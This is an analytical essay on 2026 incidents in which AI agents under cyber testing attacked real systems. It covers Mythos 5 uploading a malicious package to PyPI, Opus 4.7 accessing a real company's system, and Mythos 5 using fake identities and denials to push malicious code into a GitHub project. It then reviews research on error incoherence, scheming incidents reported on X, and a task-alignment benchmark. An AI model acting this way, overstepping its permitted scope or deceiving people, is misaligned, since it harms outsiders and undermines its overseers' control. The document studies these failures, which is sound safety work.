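Anthropic's first explanation relied on the models' chains of thought. Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, so Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that it had uploaded the package believing this was part of a simulation. If so, the attack was an honest mistake, much like the emptying of the 614 junctions, except that people had given the model its false belief. The remedy would be to configure the tests properly.

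Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. For the September assessment, its researchers read the chains of thought more closely, paused the transcripts to ask the models questions, and reran the models from chosen points with the evidence edited. They also examined the models' internal activity. They used all these methods on the three incidents from July, but gave the Opus 4.6 incident only a preliminary look.

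### Whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet

Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. It reached the real internet at about action 30, committed to uploading the package at about action 67 and published it at about action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One of the 15 exposed its access credentials, which the model used.

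To test whether the model could tell real systems from simulated ones, the researchers showed each piece of output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. In its chain of thought during the run, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, or 1%. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in the other 27%.

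Lack of skill therefore cannot explain the whole error, but the comparison exaggerates the bias. The separate copies had to answer a direct question, while the model in the run could ignore it. The copies also hadn't seen the instructions, which wrongly ruled out internet access. A reasonable agent that had seen them should read the same evidence differently.

Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that everything is simulated, and each piece of evidence is twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. After one piece, the agent should still be 98% sure. After seven independent pieces, it should think the real internet is more likely, and Mythos 5 had far more than seven.

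An agent could reject this arithmetic by supposing that someone had built a realistic copy of the entire internet, which would also produce realistic evidence. Mythos 5 reasoned roughly this way. After finding a number of real web addresses, it called the environment a very elaborate simulated internet, and it mistook the security companies' scanners for scripted actors. But building such a copy for a single exercise would be enormously expensive, so an agent should require strong evidence before believing that one exists. Mythos 5 never systematically tested the idea, and it did things that few exercises would call for, such as looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

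The model did briefly consider the question just after action 80. It noted that PyPI looked like the real internet, and reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack, which was not acceptable. In the same passage, it decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It evidently knew the rule it would break if it was wrong.

### How its answers changed during the run

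The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the upload, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By action 250, that share was about 15%. It fell to nearly zero after about action 870, when the model condensed its record into a summary to save space, and stayed there while the model published the package. After another summary at about action 1,690, the share jumped to 40% and then settled at around 30%.

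Mythos 5 mostly became less willing to admit the danger as real evidence accumulated, whereas an agent that was only learning about its surroundings should have become more willing. The jump after the later summary suggests that its answers also depended heavily on what its notes contained.

Some of Claude's answers varied with things that should not matter if it was answering honestly. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary questioning and 27% of the time when the researchers presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read. It was also slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than just after a harmless one (17%). Anthropic says neither effect is large.

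When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When reminded that it had promised not to take the step against a real target, it called the 5% a lazy hedge, lowered it to 1–2% or less without any new evidence, and carried on.

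### What happened when the evidence changed

Stronger evidence that its environment is real should stop an agent that is making an honest mistake. The researchers reran Mythos 5 from two early points after adding details to earlier output that made the internet look more obviously real or fake. At action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs in every version. In the reruns from action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs, again with no clear effect of the evidence.

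A model could mention in 88% of runs that a target might be real and still think it unlikely. When the researchers asked at the end of these reruns whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged this in 17% of runs with added evidence that the targets were real and 10% of unchanged runs, and the margins of error overlapped. The added evidence may therefore have changed what the model mentioned more than what it believed. That weakens the case that Mythos 5 knowingly attacked real systems, but not the case that it was careless, because a careful agent would have stopped to check a possibility it had just raised.

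When the researchers added a line to the output stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 went on to upload the package by its original route fell to 0%. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. This is good evidence that attacking real systems was not a goal in itself for Mythos 5. But as with the live folder earlier, an agent that gives too little weight to harm may also stop once the harm is certain.

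### Reminders and momentum

Mythos 5 might have misunderstood the limits of the exercise as well as its surroundings. The researchers tested this by inserting a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. When the message was the last thing it read before acting, it stopped in 90% of reruns. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, 45% with two turns and 40% with three.

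If the model had only lacked information about the scope, it should have kept that information for three turns, since the message was still in its context. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already been following it. Sinha and colleagues may have measured a milder version of this effect, called self-conditioning, in a far simpler task where past errors made new ones more likely.

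The experiment may exaggerate the effect. If the turns after an early reminder came from the original transcript, the edited record would show a model that had read the reminder and ignored it. A model continuing that record may infer that the reminder did not apply. Even so, a user who states a limit once at the start of a long task should not rely on it still working many hours later.

### Weak evidence from inside the model

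Anthropic also used two tools to look for signs that Mythos 5 privately doubted the simulation. The template lens measures how closely a model's internal activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. A natural language autoencoder briefly describes, in ordinary language, what the internal activity represents.

Both tools found hints of hidden doubt. When the model described its environment as simulated, activity linked to words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model explicitly referred to a simulation for 234 actions, and for 44 of these the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real. The autoencoder also found persistent signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless.

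None of this shows that Mythos 5 was lying. The first difference is small, and the autoencoder can produce false descriptions. To interpret the 44 cases, one would need to know how often the tool gives the same signal when a model really is in a simulation. Anthropic gives an innocent explanation for the signs of rationalisation. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe that text. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

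### The internal research model

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, tried much harder to find out where it was. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet and spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. Some evidence, such as implausibly fast replies, did point to a simulation. The model concluded that it was inside a full replica.

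This model's reading of the evidence was also biased, though less than Mythos 5's. It labelled 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a separate copy labelled 66% as real. In replays, it concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time. But when asked whether its reasoning had been biased, it admitted at least some bias every time, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real.

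At the end of its run, the model recognised a real company's name and stopped, which looks like an honest mistake followed by a correction. But when the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If runs that continue tend to keep continuing, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

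This model still responded to evidence about whether the company was real. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they began its chain of thought with a statement that the company was real.

The researchers also removed much of the problem by telling the model that it could end the task, without penalty, if a fault had made it impossible. In every rerun, the model then gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A model pursuing only the flag would have continued. The early version of Opus 4.6 provides similar evidence. After accidentally making its own target unreachable, it tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software blocked the command. It went on to attack a third party and never questioned in its chain of thought whether it had permission.

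### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 had failed to solve the exercise by about action 1,800. It then came across a real company whose name was nearly identical to the fictional company's. When asked whether this was a real operating company, it said yes in 89% of answers, and in 75% it said it was authorised to access the system. It reasoned that the company must be taking part because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched.

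If that belief drove the attack, evidence that the company was real should have little effect on Claude's behavior, but evidence that it lacked permission should have a large one. The researchers added a registration record showing that the company was years old, then tried a notice on the company's system forbidding access, and finally a message from the operator forbidding it.

| Added evidence | Runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real system | Runs in which it did more than read |
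|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Registration record | 67% | 17% |
| Notice forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| Operator's message | 0% | 0% |

This is close to what we would expect from an honest mistake about permission. But Opus 4.7 could have discovered the mistake on its own. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. In replays without such questions, ownership or permission came up in its chain of thought only 1.5% of the time.

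The model's own estimates also count against it. When the researchers offered it three explanations of the system, it gave an average probability of 25% that the system belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. An agent that thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it is about to break into an innocent company's database should not go ahead. Nobody asked the model for an estimate in the original run, so we don't know what it would have said then. But it is also reckless for an agent to alter strangers' data without considering the odds.

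### The UK institute's test

AISI had a separate incident in the same month, in which the models had internet access by design rather than through a configuration error. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute allowed this access to measure what the models could do under realistic conditions, and that it had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

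In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When the project's maintainer resisted, the model created false identities to press for approval. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user called the code malicious, Mythos 5 denied any wrongdoing and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake, but had substituted another version of the attack. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

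In its September assessment, Anthropic had written that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its four incidents. Here the agent concealed its intentions from the people it was attacking. This doesn't prove that it had a wrong goal, because an agent that took the maintainer for a character in the exercise might regard deceiving him as part of the exercise. The chain of thought that iTnews quotes only partly supports this explanation, since the agent judged that GitHub was probably real, though it apparently concluded that the developers there belonged to the exercise.

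AISI found faults in its own test. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the intended scope. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid attacking outsiders or deceiving people, because it thought models with alignment training did not need to be told.

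### Two analyses in October

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of this incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) used replays, as in September. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

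The replays produced very different results before and after the attack began. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), editing the model's notes beforehand to warn that its actions could harm real people cut the rate from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was underway, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5%. Anthropic again blamed momentum. The model's notes on its progress seemed to lead it to assume its approach was already sound. It even treated the project's maintainers as simulated while describing other people in the same discussion as real.

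AISI got a different result from a seemingly similar change. Its researchers recreated the test as a simulation and gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far. The Indian Express reports that they repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate did not fall. This may be because a summary of past actions puts the model in the middle of its plan, where Anthropic's evidence also made little difference. The wording may matter too, because a warning about harm draws attention to the consequences, while a fact about the target's identity may not.

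AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Of all the findings, this one most undermines the idea that the attacks were honest mistakes, but how much it does so depends on how the researchers asked. According to the Indian Express, they either let the model continue or asked it about harm. If the answers came from separate copies, the copies that attacked may never have thought about harm, which would make them negligent. A copy that gave the answer and attacked anyway would have acted knowingly.

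Mythos 5's errors also fell in one direction. It gave many invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated but, according to The Indian Express, none for thinking that they were real. Honest confusion should produce both kinds of error. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models, including, according to The Indian Express, GPT-6 Astra.

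AISI (2026) describes the incident as partly an alignment failure, and defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. This definition is closer to outcome alignment than to intent alignment, because a model that breaks a limit by honest mistake also fails to meet it. We therefore can't tell from AISI's description alone whether the incident came from an honest mistake or a wrong goal.

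### Whether newer models have the same fault

In September, Anthropic compared its models in a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after they wrote that the environment was fake. They were right, so they might cause severe harm less often on real systems. But AISI recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 wrote the same when it was not in one.

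According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that someone is evaluating them.

Anthropic has some evidence that training matters. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included a few early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Training for the second left them out and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic chose it. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it retrained a copy from midway through training with a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, this copy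 scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

That experiment shows how to reduce the bias but not where it came from, and Anthropic found no single cause. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the websites it was using were simulated, which they were. A model trained in simulations may come to assume that it is always in one. But this kind of excuse became rarer as training went on, so the training did not obviously reward it.

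### How far to trust Anthropic's verdict

Anthropic made the models, ran the experiments and chose which results to emphasise. Each diagnosis suits the company. If the cause was operational failure, much of the blame falls on a test environment that a partner had built. Biased reasoning is a more serious charge, but Anthropic says current training can probably fix it and its newer models already show less of it. The finding also supports the company's public case for slowing the development of the most powerful systems.

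On the other hand, Anthropic replaced a lenient diagnosis with a harsher one, admitted a mistake in training and published the full Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. It also acknowledged that its checks before release, which had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, had not revealed misalignment this severe. In the later simulated exercise, Opus 4.8 did severe harm in 39% of runs, less than half Mythos 5's rate.

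Anthropic acknowledges limits in its methods. Its researchers relied heavily on language models to classify the results and could not check every label by hand. They have more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. A change in wording could change a model's answers, and reruns began from transcripts that already contained harmful behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. The researchers say they trust the chain of thought and the models' answers most, because they have the most experience with them. But trusting the chain of thought too much misled Anthropic in July. Where this evidence conflicts with the reruns, the reruns deserve more weight than Anthropic gives them, because they don't depend on the model's honesty.

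METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. It would have access to further transcripts and to employees, whom Anthropic allowed to share confidential information. None of the figures above come from METR.

### Honest mistake, wrong goal or something between

The false instructions and the response to an unambiguous correction are the best evidence that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake. But even if it sincerely believed throughout that the target was simulated, it would still have acted wrongly by its own estimates. At a 5% chance that the target was real, the attack would be justified only if breaking into a stranger's system did less than about 19 times as much harm as solving an exercise did good. At 1%, the limit would be 99 times, and a real attack on strangers is probably still worse than that.

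A more sinister wrong goal also fits the evidence poorly. We would expect a model with its own agenda to use its access for something other than the exercise. Anthropic found no sign of this in any of the incidents, and AISI also concluded that the agents acted to complete their task.

Biased reasoning with recklessness explains more of the evidence, including errors that lean towards continuing, reminders whose effect fades, and a model that stops when the facts leave no way to justify continuing. Recklessness counts as a wrong goal under the definitions used here, but biased reasoning is harder to classify. It could come from giving too much weight to finishing, or from a flaw in how the model handles long records, which would be a lack of skill. Telling Mythos 5 the exact odds that its target was real, in a record with no earlier attack, would help to show which.

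The distinction also affects which remedy to choose. Isolating the test networks would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, and a working way to give up on the task might have prevented two of them. Correct information about what it was permitted to do would probably have stopped Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 also needed different training, because at AISI it attacked real people on a network that was working as its operators intended.

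## Whether more capable systems fail at random or consistently

In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. If more capable systems keep failing irregularly like this, rerunning a task or taking a vote across runs will expose many of their failures. If their failures become more consistent, those checks will catch fewer of them, and a system with a wrong goal will pursue it in run after run.

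### The "hot mess" conjecture

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory. Arguments about the danger of very capable AI often assume instead that such a system would pursue one goal relentlessly. In the standard example, a paperclip company tells an AI to maximise production, and the AI overthrows governments and covers the Earth in factories. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that humans, apparently the most intelligent animals, constantly undermine their own plans. He also observed that when language models misbehave, the cause is almost never a rival goal, and small changes in the prompt often change the result.

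He tested the idea on 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. He didn't tell them what he expected to find. In every category, the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent were the ones that the second group ranked as less coherent.

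The survey measured opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Their instructions combined several definitions of it: how well a single fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A simple entity scores well on the first just because it does so little. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, and seem less so only because we understand fewer of their actions. The choice of organisations may also have distorted the result. Organisations that are neither clever nor well coordinated rarely become prominent, so a list of prominent ones can show a trade-off between the two qualities that doesn't exist among organisations in general.

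Even if AI systems become less coherent as they become more intelligent, they could still become more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that share falls from 80% to 40%, the agent becomes five times as effective.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

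In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, used measurements instead of opinions. They ran the same model on the same question many times and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its individual answers scatter around that average.

Write the right answer $y$ as a list with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for every other option. Let $f$ be the model's answer on one run, written in the same way, and $\hat f$ its average over many runs. Then

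$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{\|y-\hat f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

*Error incoherence* is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model answers each question the same way every time, and approaches 1 as variance between runs accounts for more of the error.

Suppose a model picks the right option in 40% of runs and each of two wrong options in 30%. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), so its squared bias is $0.6^2+0.3^2+0.3^2=0.54$. Its variance is $0.4\times0.6+0.3\times0.7+0.3\times0.7=0.66$. The total error is 1.2, and variance makes up 55% of it. The table compares this model with three others.

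| What the model does | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks the right option 40% of the time and two wrong ones 30% each | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Picks the right option 99% of the time and one wrong one 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |
| Always reports probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |

When a question has only two possible outcomes, error incoherence is the share of runs that succeed. Any rare failure therefore counts as almost entirely incoherent, whatever caused it. If a model honestly reports the same uncertainty on every run, its error counts as entirely systematic, because it never gives the right answer a probability of 1.

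For most of their multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues used a version based on probabilities. It defines the error as $-\ln f_c$, where $f_c$ is the probability that the model gives to the right option:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln f_c]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)+\mathbb{E}\,[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\bar f$ is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. The overall trends were similar with both versions, but the choice can matter a lot on a single question. For example, a third version, which looks only at the model's most common answer, gives the model in the table's second row no bias, because that model's most common answer is right.

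### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which have since been replaced by much stronger models. The tested models answered science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and safety questions, for example about being disconnected. They also fixed software in SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the prompts for those attempts used ten different sets of worked examples, so some of the variance came from those changes.

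On the software tasks, the score was the share of automated tests that the model's code passed. Error incoherence here is roughly the chance that, if one run fails a test, another run of the same task would pass it. The calculation assumes that the tests are right, but OpenAI's audit found that some of them are faulty. If a faulty test rejects a correct solution every time, the calculation counts this as a systematic error by the model, so the true incoherence is probably higher than measured.

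The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them, or by how many actions it took. Error incoherence rose with length for every model on GPQA and the software tasks, although its starting level and rate of increase varied. The trend was the same but noisier on the safety questions. When the researchers removed the answer options from those questions, leaving no defined right answer to measure bias against, the models' written answers still usually varied more when the reasoning was longer.

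Harder questions usually come with longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained the trend. They split the runs on each question at that question's median reasoning length. The longer runs had clearly higher error incoherence and about the same accuracy. Splitting the software-task runs by number of actions gave the same result.

This is the paper's most reliable finding, but it does not show that reasoning for longer causes scattered errors. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run may instead be a sign that the model has gone wrong, as with the overlong Tower of Hanoi answers that Meyerson and colleagues discarded. Hägele and colleagues did not test the mechanism, but they checked how often the Qwen models wrote "Wait", a possible sign of self-correction,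 and found no clear pattern.

Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. For the model in the worked example, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.66 to 0.066 and error incoherence from 55% to 11%. The squared bias would stay at 0.54.

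### Model size gives mixed results

Whether larger models failed more randomly depended on how hard the question was. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. With size, the errors of Google's Gemma 3 models became less random in four of the five groups and slightly more random in the hardest. The errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more random on the hardest questions.

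A model's error incoherence can rise even when its bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2, and that making it ten times larger divides the squared bias by ten, to 0.08, but only halves the variance, to 0.1. Its total error falls from 1 to 0.18, while its error incoherence rises from 20% to 56%.

Hägele and colleagues observed this pattern in an artificial setting. They wanted to know whether a model first learns the right goal or first learns to pursue a goal reliably, so they trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

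$$F(x)=\tfrac12(x-b)^{\mathsf T}A(x-b)$$

The lowest point is $b$, and the matrix $A$ makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. The researchers generated 20,000 paths that moved downhill in steps of fixed length, then trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position. Each network then started from 4,096 different points and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

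That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. The networks always chose their most probable output, so the variation came from the starting points, and a network restarted from the same point would have followed the same path. An error that recurs like this is systematic in the sense used here, but it counts as variance in the experiment. The small networks' bias is also an odd model of a wrong goal, because they drifted from the right path for lack of skill at imitating the program.

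The paper lists the survey, the artificial task and the hardest Qwen questions as evidence that larger or more intelligent systems are often more incoherent. Only the Qwen experiment measured how a language model's answers vary between runs, and its results were mixed. After criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post about the paper. The revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent, and one co-author apologised for sloppy passages in the first version.

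The paper still predicts that future failures will be more incoherent, on the grounds that more capable models will take on longer tasks. But how long or hard a task is depends on the model. A question that Sonnet 4 reasoned about at length may be easy for a model released a year later, and larger models failed more consistently on easy questions. The prediction holds only if people keep giving models work near the limit of what they can do.

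### Whether the measure captures coherence

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that error incoherence has little to do with whether a system coherently pursues a goal. It describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of this model's error is incoherent, but that is no reason to think it won't pursue goals its users would reject. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent by this measure.

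One of the authors replied that the imaginary model would still be an improvement, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. The measurements support at most the claim about copies, because they compare separate runs and do not show whether an agent keeps to one aim within a run. Another reply concedes this and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the paper measured.

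The UK institute's test of Mythos 5 illustrates how an agent can choose its aim erratically and then pursue it persistently. If all 43 runs had been attempts at the same task, scored only on whether the model overstepped, its error incoherence would have been 79%. By that measure its behaviour looks fairly random. Yet in the most serious run it kept attacking one software project despite the maintainer's resistance.

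The result also depends on what the tester records. If an agent always destroys a database but uses a different method each time, a tester who records whether the database survived will find only bias, while one who records the commands will find a lot of variance.

Bias also covers both honest mistakes and wrong goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief about chemistry, but the paper describes failures dominated by bias as systematic misalignment, meaning consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. Systems with right or wrong goals can fail either randomly or systematically, as the earlier table showed.

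Hägele and colleagues divide bias differently, into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They think the second gap was negligible in their tasks but could dominate if developers train very capable models on badly specified objectives, so they recommend more attention to reward hacking. That advice is sensible, but the most worrying source of consistent failure was largely absent from their experiments.

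Critics also complained that the paper assumes no model will deliberately deceive its testers. The author replied that such a model would show up as bias, since it would consistently produce an outcome nobody intended. That is true only if the tests catch the deception. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test makes no errors in those tests to divide into bias and variance.

The increase in error incoherence with length was not inevitable, so it is less convincing to complain that the result is trivial because harder tasks cause more mistakes. Mistakes count as variance only if they differ between runs. If a model failed every test in a set at the same rate, its error incoherence would fall as the tests got harder, since fewer reruns would succeed. The comparison within each question is also hard to explain by difficulty alone.

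The measure also groups together failures that need different remedies. An agent may forget a limit it read hours earlier, fail to look for a danger that one command would have revealed, or understand the danger and give it too little weight. Repeating the limit just before the risky action should help with the first problem, and prompting the agent to gather information should help with the second. Only failures that persist after both changes point clearly towards a wrong goal. Anthropic's reminder experiment on Mythos 5 was this kind of test. Nobody has sorted the errors in *The Hot Mess of AI* this way, so we don't know which type accounts for the increase with length.

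### What incident records can add

Benchmarks with one right answer reveal little about the harm agents do in ordinary use. Incident records come from real use, but they depend on who noticed a failure and chose to report it. Databases such as the AI Incident Database draw heavily on news reports, so they favour novel or dramatic cases and can take weeks or months to add a case. An increase in entries may reflect more failures or just greater interest from journalists.

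In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched the social network X for cases of AI scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned without being covert. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside signs of deception, misbehaviour or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9, and 895 scored 5 or more. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

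The number of incidents found rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first filter grew 1.7-fold, and the number that combined AI with a negative reaction grew 1.3-fold. More discussion on X therefore does not explain the whole rise.

The highest-scoring incident received an 8. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which included nothing like this.

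To separate malfunction from intent, the researchers told Claude to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. A score of 5 required clear evidence, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than a mundane one. This rule keeps many honest mistakes out of the count, but because the researchers did not count ordinary errors separately, the study cannot show whether wrong goals are becoming a larger share of failures. If ordinary errors also grew 4.9-fold, the share would not have changed.

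The results also depend on how accurately Claude applies the rule. The researchers compared Claude's scores with those of two human experts on 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus, and the experts scored 0.70 against each other. That is good agreement, but 52 posts are too few to rule out a small rate of false alarms. If Claude wrongly counted one post in 400 as an incident, it would produce about 460 false reports, about half of the 895. About three quarters of the incidents also received the lowest qualifying score, so a slightly stricter standard would have excluded them.

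If the false alarm rate had stayed constant, false alarms would have grown only 1.7-fold, in line with the number of posts Claude examined, so they could not explain the whole increase. A better alternative explanation is that people used agents more, and for longer tasks. If the number of agent runs grew fivefold over those months, a 4.9-fold rise in incidents would mean that the failure rate stayed about the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no count of runs. OpenAI does have such a count for its own training, where it detected concealed mistakes far less often in GPT-6 Astra's summaries than in those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison covers only one behaviour at one company, but the rate fell rather than rose.

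Records of this kind provide even less evidence about whether failures are random, because each incident happened once, to one user, and the researchers did not rerun the agent. The agent that attacked the maintainer might do so every time someone rejected its code or once in 10,000 rejections, and a post on X would look the same in either case.

### Capability and keeping to the task

A benchmark can count every run and give each model the same opportunities to misbehave. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test whether more capable agents are better at keeping to their task. Its Task Alignment Benchmark adapts 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that an agent does from a computer's command line.

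For each task, the researchers removed a necessary piece of information from the user's request and put it somewhere the agent would naturally look, such as a comment in a code file. Next to this "cue" they placed a "distractor", an unrelated instruction such as to create a marker file. A good agent should use the cue and ignore the distractor, though an agent could obey the distractor and still finish the task.

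The benchmark's score for task alignment is the product of two rates, $T=U\times R$. Cue use, $U$, is how often an agent solves the altered task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it could solve with the original instructions. Distraction resistance, $R$, is how often the agent leaves the distractor alone after seeing it. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Cue use | Distraction resistance | Task alignment |
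|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

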